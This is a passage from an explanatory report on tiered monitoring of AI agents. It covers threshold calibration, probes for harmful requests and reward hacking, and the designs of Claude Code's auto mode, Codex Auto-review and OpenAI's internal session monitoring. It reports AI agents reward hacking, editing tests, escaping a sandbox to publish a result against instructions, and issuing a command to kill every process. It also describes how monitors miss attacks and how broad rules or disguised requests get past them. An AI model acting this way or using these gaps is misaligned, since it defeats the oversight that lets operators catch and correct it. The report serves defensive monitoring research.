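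The judges' own probabilities were overconfident. Jung and colleagues therefore asked each judge the same question several times, each time with sample judgments from a different person, and averaged the answers. On one benchmark this reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from 22 percentage points to under 10.

To find a judge's threshold, they start from a very strict value, such as 0.999, and compare the verdicts above it with people's choices. They then calculate an upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement. If 20 of 200 verdicts disagree with people, for example, the observed rate is 10% but the limit, at 90% confidence, is about 13%. They keep lowering the threshold while this limit stays within the tolerated rate α, and stop before it goes over. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then satisfies

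P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

On real chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases, a target of 85% agreement and a δ of 10%. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits, but gave no verdict on 37% of the cases. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement, without the safety margin, it met the target in only 54% of splits.

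The version above asked each judge five times and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. The savings came from a setup that asked each judge only once. With a target of 80%, that cascade cost 78.5% less than GPT-4 and left 22% of cases undecided. A cascade without GPT-4 cost 87.4% less and left 32% undecided. These costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models, and someone would still have to deal with the undecided cases.

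#### Guarantees when harm is rare

A guarantee of overall agreement is almost no use for monitoring, because a judge that cleared every action would agree with people on 99.99% of the company's traffic. The company needs a guarantee on recall, which is harder to get. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) proves that when a collection contains few positive cases, no method in a broad class can guarantee a recall target on every possible collection and also keep precision high. Unless a method labels a large share of the low-scoring actions, it can't rule out that some of the few harmful ones are among them, so it has to flag almost everything to guarantee recall. Using staged harmful cases avoids this problem only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

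Some guarantees also hold less often than promised. The method from *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large samples. When Zeighami and colleagues tested the method, in some cases it missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the permitted failure rate was 10%. Their own method, BARGAIN, avoids the approximation. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, BARGAIN met its accuracy targets in at least 95% of runs on every task, as promised, but sent more documents to the expensive model than LOTUS did.

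### When traffic drifts or an opponent adapts

All the guarantees based on labelled cases assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new agent, tool or customer can break that assumption. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts and then tested their probes on very long ones. One probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary long ones. Another missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones.

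Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when traffic changes, the conformal guarantee's limit on missed harm rises from α to at most α + n × d. Here n is the number of calibration cases, and d is the largest difference between any event's probability in the old traffic and in the new. With 100 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, a difference of only 0.1% raises the guaranteed limit to 20%. This is a worst case, and the real effect may be much smaller. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. If only the mix of actions has changed, a company can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common.

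A company can keep watch for rising error rates by paying for a few labels at a time, as in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026). Suppose it wants to know whether its reviewer model still wrongly blocks no more than 5% of the actions it receives. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and a person checks randomly chosen verdicts. Each check multiplies the stake by

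1 + λ × (error − 0.05)

where error is 1 for a wrong block and 0 otherwise. With λ = 5, a wrong block multiplies the stake by 5.75 and any other verdict multiplies it by 0.75. As long as the true rate stays at or below 5%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the mix of actions changes completely. A stake of 20 is therefore a good reason to set the thresholds again.

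An opponent who can try several versions of an action will use one that scores below the threshold, which breaks the assumption more thoroughly than drift does. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that calibrates on the worst result among a fixed set of alterations to each case. Its guarantee covers only those alterations, which can't include every way to write a shell command.

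## What have experiments with cheap first stages found?

Several experiments have measured how well small classifiers could serve as a first tier, but most tested detection of harmful requests to chatbots, not harmful actions by agents. The studies closest to agent oversight tested detection of cheating on tasks.

### Classifiers that reuse the watched model's work

The strongest classifier that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested was a full-sized language model retrained to recognize requests about biological weapons. It cost about as much to run as the model it protected. They wanted to know how much of its work a cheaper classifier could do.

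Claude models wrote all of the roughly 70,000 training prompts, following a written policy on what to allow. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of dangerous questions and another 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, people hired to look for ways past a model's safeguards. Many of the harmless test prompts only looked dangerous, so false alarms were probably more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

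Retraining only the last layer of the watched model worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the watched model. Retraining more layers did not clearly improve performance. A probe with a moving average performed between the separate classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute, while a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier.

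When the full-sized classifier was the second tier, both the moving-average probe and the retrained layer cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the full-sized classifier costs 100 units per prompt. On the paper's illustrative figures, the retrained layer then costs about 4.25 units and the probe 0.1. A tenfold saving limits the average cost to 10 units per prompt, so by the cost formula the retrained layer can escalate at most 5.75% of harmless prompts and the probe 9.9%. With a budget of 5 units, the limits fall to 0.75% and 4.9%, which helps explain why the probe was the best first tier on tight budgets.

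The cascade slightly outperformed the full-sized classifier alone when the first tier escalated many prompts. If the first tier escalated very few, the cascade could do worse than the first tier alone, because it could flag only the prompts that were escalated.

The tenfold saving was measured on a fixed set of prompts from red-teamers who were attacking other Claude models and didn't know about the new classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes in particular might do worse if attackers targeted them directly, because probes are part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

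#### A smaller saving on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues got a smaller saving from a similar design. They used a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets, including medical notes and records of models using tools. The cascade sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two models' scores.

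The probe and a language model together typically did as well as a language model alone, using a half to a third of the compute. For example, a cascade that sent only 40% of cases to a retrained model with 8 billion parameters did as well as that model did on all the cases. Adding a model with 1 billion parameters improved the result even though it was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The cascade did not beat the strongest language model in the comparison, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but came close with much less compute.

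Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so a good probe could probably clear a far larger share of a company's ordinary traffic than of the test set. But the tests left out conversations with ambiguous stakes, where a second opinion would be most useful.

A conversation can also have high stakes without being harmful, for example if it is about a patient's medication and everyone in it behaves well. A probe for high stakes therefore estimates the possible loss, L, in the escalation rule more than the probability of harm, p. A company could use it to decide which of its agents' tasks deserve expensive checks, but would need another monitor to find out whether anything was wrong.

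### Systems built for Claude and Gemini

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built four systems to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first judged questions and answers separately. The second used one larger classifier to judge each answer together with its question. The third was a cascade of two language models, the first about a third the size of the second. The fourth replaced the smaller model with a probe.

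| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system cost about a fortieth as much as the single larger classifier. A newer model and more efficient software made the second tier about three times cheaper, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 14.

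Most of the reduction in compute came from replacing the first-tier language model with a probe, which uses almost none. If running the second tier on one exchange takes one unit of compute, the first-tier language model took about a third of a unit. About 10% of exchanges were escalated, adding 0.1 units per exchange on average, so the first tier accounted for 77% of the total of 0.43 units. With a probe as the first tier and 5.5% of exchanges escalated, the total falls to about 0.055 units, consistent with the eightfold reduction the paper reports relative to the cascade of two language models.

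The second tier in the final system doesn't simply overrule the probe. It combines both scores, before they pass through the sigmoid function:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score

If the probe gives +4 and the language model −4, the final score is +0.4, so a confident probe still affects the result when the language model disagrees. The combination did better than either monitor alone on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past Claude's safeguards. It also did better than a combination of two language models, whose scores were more strongly correlated. The researchers chose the weights for the combinations on the same data they used to test them, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

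To measure false refusals, the researchers ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it interfere. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, about one in 110 of those the probe escalated. The paper compares this with 0.38% for an older published system, but its own version of that generation of system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Adding the probe therefore saved a lot of compute but did not reduce refusals.

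The evidence on security is weaker than it looks in the table. The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8 per 100,000, which is above the oldest system's measured rate of 1.9. The target questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed between some of the tests. In about 1,700 hours of work, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final system.

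#### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read about a million tokens at once. Training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The same problem matters for monitoring agents, because their histories grow long.

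| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but its score is still an average over the whole prompt, so it can miss a short attack in a long one. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over every ten-token stretch and uses the highest. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed fewer attacks in long prompts than Flash did. The smaller language model, Flash-Lite, missed more than half of those attacks, so replacing a probe with a small reviewer model would not necessarily prevent such misses.

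At this threshold, the linear probe would be useless as a first tier for long inputs. But its false positive rate would be 0.5%, so an operator who watched only the number of flags would think it was working well.

The selected probe did worse than Flash on two other kinds of attack. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that an AI had disguised, compared with 21%. The cascade that slightly outperformed Flash on its own sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. That alone would give about a twelvefold saving, so the fiftyfold saving that the paper also reports must come from escalating fewer prompts or shorter ones.

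Beyond a certain point, escalating more prompts to Flash increased the error, because Flash made mistakes on cases that the probe had judged correctly. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second tier gave worse results than Flash at every level of spending.

### A probe that stops early

A cascade doesn't need separate monitors. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built one probe that does more work when it is unsure. It starts as an ordinary linear probe. If the result is unclear, it adds a term for combinations of two activations, then of three, and so on up to five:

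score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + …

The second sum lets the probe detect suspicious combinations of things that aren't suspicious on their own. Suppose one activation is high when a text mentions passwords and another is high when it mentions sending files. Both topics are common in harmless text, and a linear probe can only add the two activations' separate contributions. The hᵢhⱼ term is large only when both activations are high.

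After each term, the probe applies the sigmoid function to the running total and stops if the result is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, a prompt whose linear score is −6 gets 0.002, so the probe clears it at once. A linear score of 0.5 gives 0.62, so the probe computes the second term. If that adds 2, the result rises to 0.92 and the probe flags the prompt without computing the rest.

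Oldfield and colleagues trained these probes on about 87,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the linear probe scored 86.9 and the full five-term version scored 88.5. Stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as the full version, while using only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe.

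The compute saved here matters little, because even the full version has only about 1.4 million parameters. That is 257 times as many as the linear probe, but a tiny fraction of the watched model's 27 billion. An operator could run all five terms on every prompt with little added compute. The small gain in accuracy is more useful, since it could reduce how often a cascade needs a language model. Even that gain is uncertain, because adding terms sometimes made the results worse.

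The probes also raised more false alarms on a different collection of real prompts, only about 7% of which were toxic. The linear probe flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, and its precision (the share of flagged prompts that were toxic) was 33%. The full version flagged 8% of the harmless prompts, with a precision of 44%. Some of these errors arose because the two collections were labelled by different standards of harm. The second collection labelled some crude jokes harmless, but the probes had learned to flag such jokes from the first collection's labels.

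### Detecting reward hacking in agents' runs

*Reward hacking* means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests or copy the expected answers out of them. Unlike a dangerous question, reward hacking often shows only in a sequence of actions, so detecting it is more like monitoring agents.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small language model (14 million parameters) to recognize reward hacking. The training took 15 hours on a laptop. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs in which agents worked on command-line tasks. Of the 7,114 runs, 2,386 were successful hacks by agents told to cheat. In another 2,376, the agents were told to cheat but did not succeed by cheating. The remaining 2,352 were honest solutions by agents that were not told to cheat.

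The small detector caught 83% of the hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. On an easier test, which left out the agents that were told to cheat but did not, the detector caught 91% and GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 costs about one cent per run and the detector about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The comparison is rough because the figure for GPT-5.4 is a commercial price, while the figure for the detector covers only electricity.

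The comparison may also favour the detector because it could partly have learned to recognize rewritten text. In Terminal-Wrench, a language model rewrote the agents' messages in the hacked runs to remove traces of the instruction to cheat, while the other runs kept their original wording. GPT-5.4 had no training examples from which to learn this shortcut.

The detector depended on those messages. When the researchers removed them and left only the commands and their output, its recall fell from 83% to 9%. A new version trained without the messages reached 23%. It mostly caught agents that inspected the files used to grade them, and missed those whose commands looked like ordinary browsing. In the original Terminal-Wrench tests, large language models that also saw only the actions caught 44%. All of these results are at a 5% false positive rate.

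Combining the two versions of the detector helped little. At a different threshold, the full version caught 143 of 167 hacks. Adding the version that saw only actions raised this to 150 but also added 43 false alarms among 333 clean runs, so the actions-only version would make a poor backstop.

Belenky and colleagues tested a detector on its own, not in a cascade, but the cost formula can be used to roughly estimate a cascade's savings. If hacks were rare and the detector escalated 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 would read about a twentieth of all runs, and the average cost would fall from one cent per run to about 0.05 cents. Recall would be at most 83%, and the separate results for the detector and GPT-5.4 don't show how many of the escalated hacks GPT-5.4 would miss.

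#### Probes for reward hacking

A detector that reads only text can't see anything that the agent leaves out of its messages. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that look for reward hacking in the agent's activations instead. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, started with simple synthetic examples of code. It took the average activations for examples with cheating and subtracted the average for examples without:

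direction = average activations with cheating − average activations without cheating

A probe can then measure how far new activations point in this direction. Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly, and found passages about gaming a measurement, such as designing computers to do well only on speed tests. This suggests that the direction represents a general idea of cheating and not just a feature of the code examples. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought missed, and that the probes worked on data quite different from their training examples.

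The same study found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models on three common agent benchmarks. If half of all runs contain reward hacking and the first tier catches 90% of it, at least 45% of runs go to the second tier, so the cascade can't cut the cost of second-tier review by much more than half. A developer with this much reward hacking would do better to fix the tasks that reward cheating than to review every case.

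The rates are so high partly because Goodfire defines cheating broadly, including agents that reason about hidden tests or reproduce a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. A company might not want to escalate such cases. Its threshold would then have to separate them from cases where an agent disables a security check, although both may activate a probe for cheating.

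### From harmful requests to harmful actions

| Study | What it looks for | Tiers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Requests about biological weapons | Probe or retrained layer, then full-sized classifier | More than 10 times cheaper, with little loss |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | Probe, then language model | Similar accuracy at a half to a third of the cost |
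| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Probe, then probe and language model combined | 5.5% escalated, 0.05% refused |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 8% escalated, slightly lower error than Flash alone |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Harmful requests | One probe with up to five terms | Close to full accuracy at little more than a linear probe's cost |
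| Belenky and colleagues | Reward hacking by agents | One small language model | 83% recall at 5% false positives |
| Goodfire | Reward hacking by agents | Probes | Caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed |

The cost calculations from experiments on requests apply to agents' actions better than the other findings do, but the first tier could escalate a much larger share of cases when agents' ordinary work looks suspicious. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of legitimate questions about computer security. A company whose agents test software for security flaws might therefore need a second tier with about ten times the capacity.

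Recall results from the request studies are much harder to generalize to agents. A request for weapon-making instructions is usually recognizable as harmful from its text, but a command to delete a branch may be harmful only because of something the user said an hour earlier. None of the request studies tested whether a probe can compare a command with what the user said before. The reward hacking studies are closer to agent oversight, but cheating on a benchmark is different from exceeding one's authority in a company's systems.

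If the final Claude system's 0.05% refusal rate applied to each action and errors were independent, the system would interrupt about 5% of harmless 110-action sessions.

Developers also have far fewer real examples of harmful actions than of harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its accuracy, which is somewhat encouraging. But half of those examples were high-stakes cases, and many companies may have fewer than 16 harmful incidents on record.

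## How do AI companies arrange the tiers in practice?

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, a cascade that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of harmful actions when it tested the system. A month after the release, OpenAI released a comparable system, Auto-review, for its own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI also monitors the agents its employees use, with a separate system that has changed a good deal since March. The session in which an agent updates a date library and then deletes branches from a shared server would go differently under each of these three systems.

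### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who had turned these permission prompts off. Auto mode has three tiers, and only the last uses a language model to approve actions.

The first tier is an allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, plus any rules the user has written. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, because version control keeps the old versions and the user can review the changes later. The third tier is a classifier that checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

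In the date library session, the agent's file reads, searches and edits therefore run immediately. The test runs are shell commands, so they go to the classifier unless the user has a narrow rule that allows them. The classifier also checks the command that lists the branches and the one that deletes them.

Broad user rules could defeat this arrangement. If a user allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can run any Python script without a check. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were that broad. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broad rules that Anthropic has listed, but Anthropic concedes that the list is bound to be incomplete.

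Clearing every edit inside the project also has a drawback. The "monitor evasion" that Transluce counted in real sessions includes disabling a test, which is usually done by editing a file inside the project. The classifier would process that edit only as part of the history when evaluating a later command, such as one that sends the code to the shared server.

#### One model, asked twice

At launch the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judges actions in two stages. In the first stage, a fast filter, the model answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Anthropic instructs it to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the same model gets the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Only this reasoning stage can block the action.

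Using one model for both stages lets them share a cache, because only the end of the prompt changes. Suppose the prompt is 20,000 tokens long and the new instruction is 200. The reasoning stage then reads only the 200 new tokens, whereas a different model would have to read all 20,200. The disadvantage is that the same model rereading the same text can correct a hasty judgment but can't supply missing information.

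The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions and a description of what the user trusts, which by default is only the repository the agent is working in. It tells the model to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should judge the script's contents. This partly solves the problem of harmless-looking commands that start harmful programs. The default rules also block running code from outside repositories.

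The model then decides whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic made this check strict on purpose, so anything the agent chose to do itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction, and a request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting them in bulk. So in the example, the filter should flag the deletion, and the reasoning stage should block it because it is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the branches on her laptop.

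Neither stage receives the agent's own messages or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore doesn't have the list of branches that the agent retrieved, or the names on it.

Anthropic found that including the agent's messages and the results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Showing it only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, gave the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

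A separate probe scans the results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but does not block anything.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, known as subagents. Inside the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a check based on the user's wishes would treat the whole task as authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and can block it before the subagent starts. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

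#### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on two sets of harmful actions: the 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
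| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

From these figures, the reasoning stage upholds about 5% of the filter's flags on harmless actions (40 of 850 for every 10,000 actions) and about 89% of its flags on overeager actions (83 of 93.4 for every 100). It upholds about 96% of the flags on the synthetic leaks. The hypothetical company's second tier, which upholds 4% of false flags and 90% of correct ones, is therefore fairly realistic.

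If all of that company's million daily actions went through this classifier, the reasoning stage would prevent about 81,000 wrong blocks a day and let through about ten more harmful actions. At $5 per wrong block and $10,000 per missed harmful action, the stage would save $405,000 a day and lose $104,000, before the cost of running it. It would break even if each wrong block cost about $1.28.

A single refusal may well be a smaller burden than that, but refusals become more disruptive as they add up. If everything the filter flagged were blocked, at a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would run into about nine wrong refusals for every 110 actions the classifier checked, compared with one for every 250 at a rate of 0.4%.

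The reasoning stage also adds little delay, because it runs rarely. Suppose 30 commands in a session reach the classifier, and reasoning about one takes five seconds. Reasoning about every command would add two and a half minutes to the session, while reasoning about 8.5% of them adds about 13 seconds.

The miss rates are less certain than the false positive rates. The classifier missed 9 of the 52 real cases, or about 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. The real cases were also about three times as likely to get through as the synthetic ones, which is a reason for caution about any monitor tested only on synthetic cases.

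#### After a refusal

Each refusal comes with a reason, so the agent in the example might ask the developer which branches she meant. Auto mode also tells the agent not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode normally brings in the user, but if the agent is running in the background and can't ask anyone, auto mode ends the process.

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 wrong refusals after about 5,000 checks on average. Few sessions include that many checks, but an agent that works for days could reach 20 refusals without doing anything wrong. Wrong refusals also seem tolerably rare in practice. The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its auto mode sessions contain any refusal, whether correct or wrong.

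#### Changes since launch

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, after a test in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. In October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps. It also stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the tokens that the classifier uses, so users have one less reason to turn auto mode off, though Anthropic still pays for the computation.

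Anthropic also gave the classifier some of the context it had lacked. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which files in the repository have unsaved changes. Before the agent sends code to a server, the classifier receives information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These facts come from specific checks, so the classifier gets this context without reading everything the agent has read. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic used changes like these to reduce the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

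Another change addresses misread consent, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined at launch. Auto mode should now refuse certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, whatever the user has said. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This prevents misread consent from causing a leak, but it also means refusing some legitimate actions, such as a developer deliberately sharing her own code.

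Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies much more on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Before Auto-review, the agent had to ask the user each time it wanted to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI had a second agent review these requests in place of the user.

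They illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Agent found a safer way after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The proportions depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox. Here the sandbox, a static check, cleared 93% of actions with almost no compute, so OpenAI could use a reasoning model to examine every remaining one, without a fast filter in between. At the time of the study, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason briefly.

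In the date library session, the agent can edit the code and run the tests without review, as long as the tests don't need network access. Downloading the new version of the library and deleting branches on the shared server both need network access, so the agent has to request approval for each. The download will almost certainly be approved. The reviewer compares the deletion request with what the developer asked for and should deny it, since OpenAI's policy covers destructive actions that risk irreversible damage.

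The reviewer sees more than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. It could therefore notice colleagues' names in the list of branches. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and updates in which the agent may present its plan too favourably. Anthropic chose to avoid both risks.

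#### How well the reviewer does

Trębacz and colleagues estimated false alarms by giving the reviewer requests that users had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 harmless requests, about as many as it refused in the illustration. Most refusals in ordinary work may therefore be false alarms, as expected when harm is rare. But users approve almost everything, so some of the requests they approved may have deserved a refusal.

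OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so the researchers relied heavily on synthetic cases:

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, including deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors | 96.1% |

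In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something that the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues say the figure for all kinds of injection is lower because most of the missed cases were not serious and researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decision. That may be right, but it is easy to be lenient when judging the severity of a case that the reviewer has already missed.

In the MonitoringBench figure, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. If each run contained three harmful requests and the reviewer's errors were independent, a reviewer that caught 66% of harmful requests would catch 96% of runs. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often a single harmful request gets through.

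The first row's catch rates for overeager actions, 90% for Auto-review and 83% for auto mode, also can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Auto mode caught 94% of the synthetic leaks. All of OpenAI's figures leave out harm done inside the sandbox, which the reviewer cannot catch.

#### Refusals and limits

When the reviewer denies a request, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means. It may continue only in a materially safer way, and otherwise must stop and ask. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Old reviews drop out of the count, so denials do not keep accumulating over a long turn, as they can in auto mode. With an ordinary denial rate of 1%, ten false alarms within 50 reviews would be extremely unlikely,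 so reaching this limit is good evidence that something unusual is happening.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval when it checks the retry, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Auto-review treats timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe.

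Codex users write overly broad rules too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Auto mode suspends such rules, whereas OpenAI advises users in its documentation to keep them narrow. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox in specific places, for example by adding a folder that the agent may edit.

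OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and testers found cases in which the reviewer approved commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on it to stop a *scheming* model, meaning one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look benign, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. They recommend other safeguards for these cases, including monitors that read the agent's chain of thought.

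OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July 2026. The company has also begun testing how its models respond to a denial. *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes OpenAI's preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra never tried to get around a denial in these tests.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

Auto mode and Auto-review decide whether a single action may run. OpenAI's internal monitoring instead started by reviewing whole sessions after they had finished.

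*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system, as the company presented it in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session, including the agent's commands and chain of thought, and looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules. It passed suspicious sessions to people, the more serious ones within 30 minutes. The system covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. Over five months it examined tens of millions of sessions and found none at the highest severity level.

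This was close to using the best monitor on everything. OpenAI could do this partly because it runs its own models, and partly because nobody had to wait for the monitor's result. Reading a session once at the end also takes less compute than rereading its history at every step.

Under this system, the agent in the date library session would have deleted the colleagues' branches without delay. GPT-5.4 would have read the session afterwards, noticed the mismatch with the developer's request and perhaps alerted a person, but too late to prevent the deletion.

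#### From finished sessions to running ones

Waiting until the end of a session to review it became harder to justify as sessions grew longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish a result, despite instructions to share it only within the company. OpenAI paused access to the model while it improved the model's training and safeguards.

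One of the new safeguards was a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions as a session develops, because steps that each seem acceptable can together lead to something no one would approve. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. To prevent the branch deletion, the monitor would have to work quickly enough to pause the session before the command ran.

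OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But in one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. A rerun also doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so the safeguards may sometimes have had nothing to catch.

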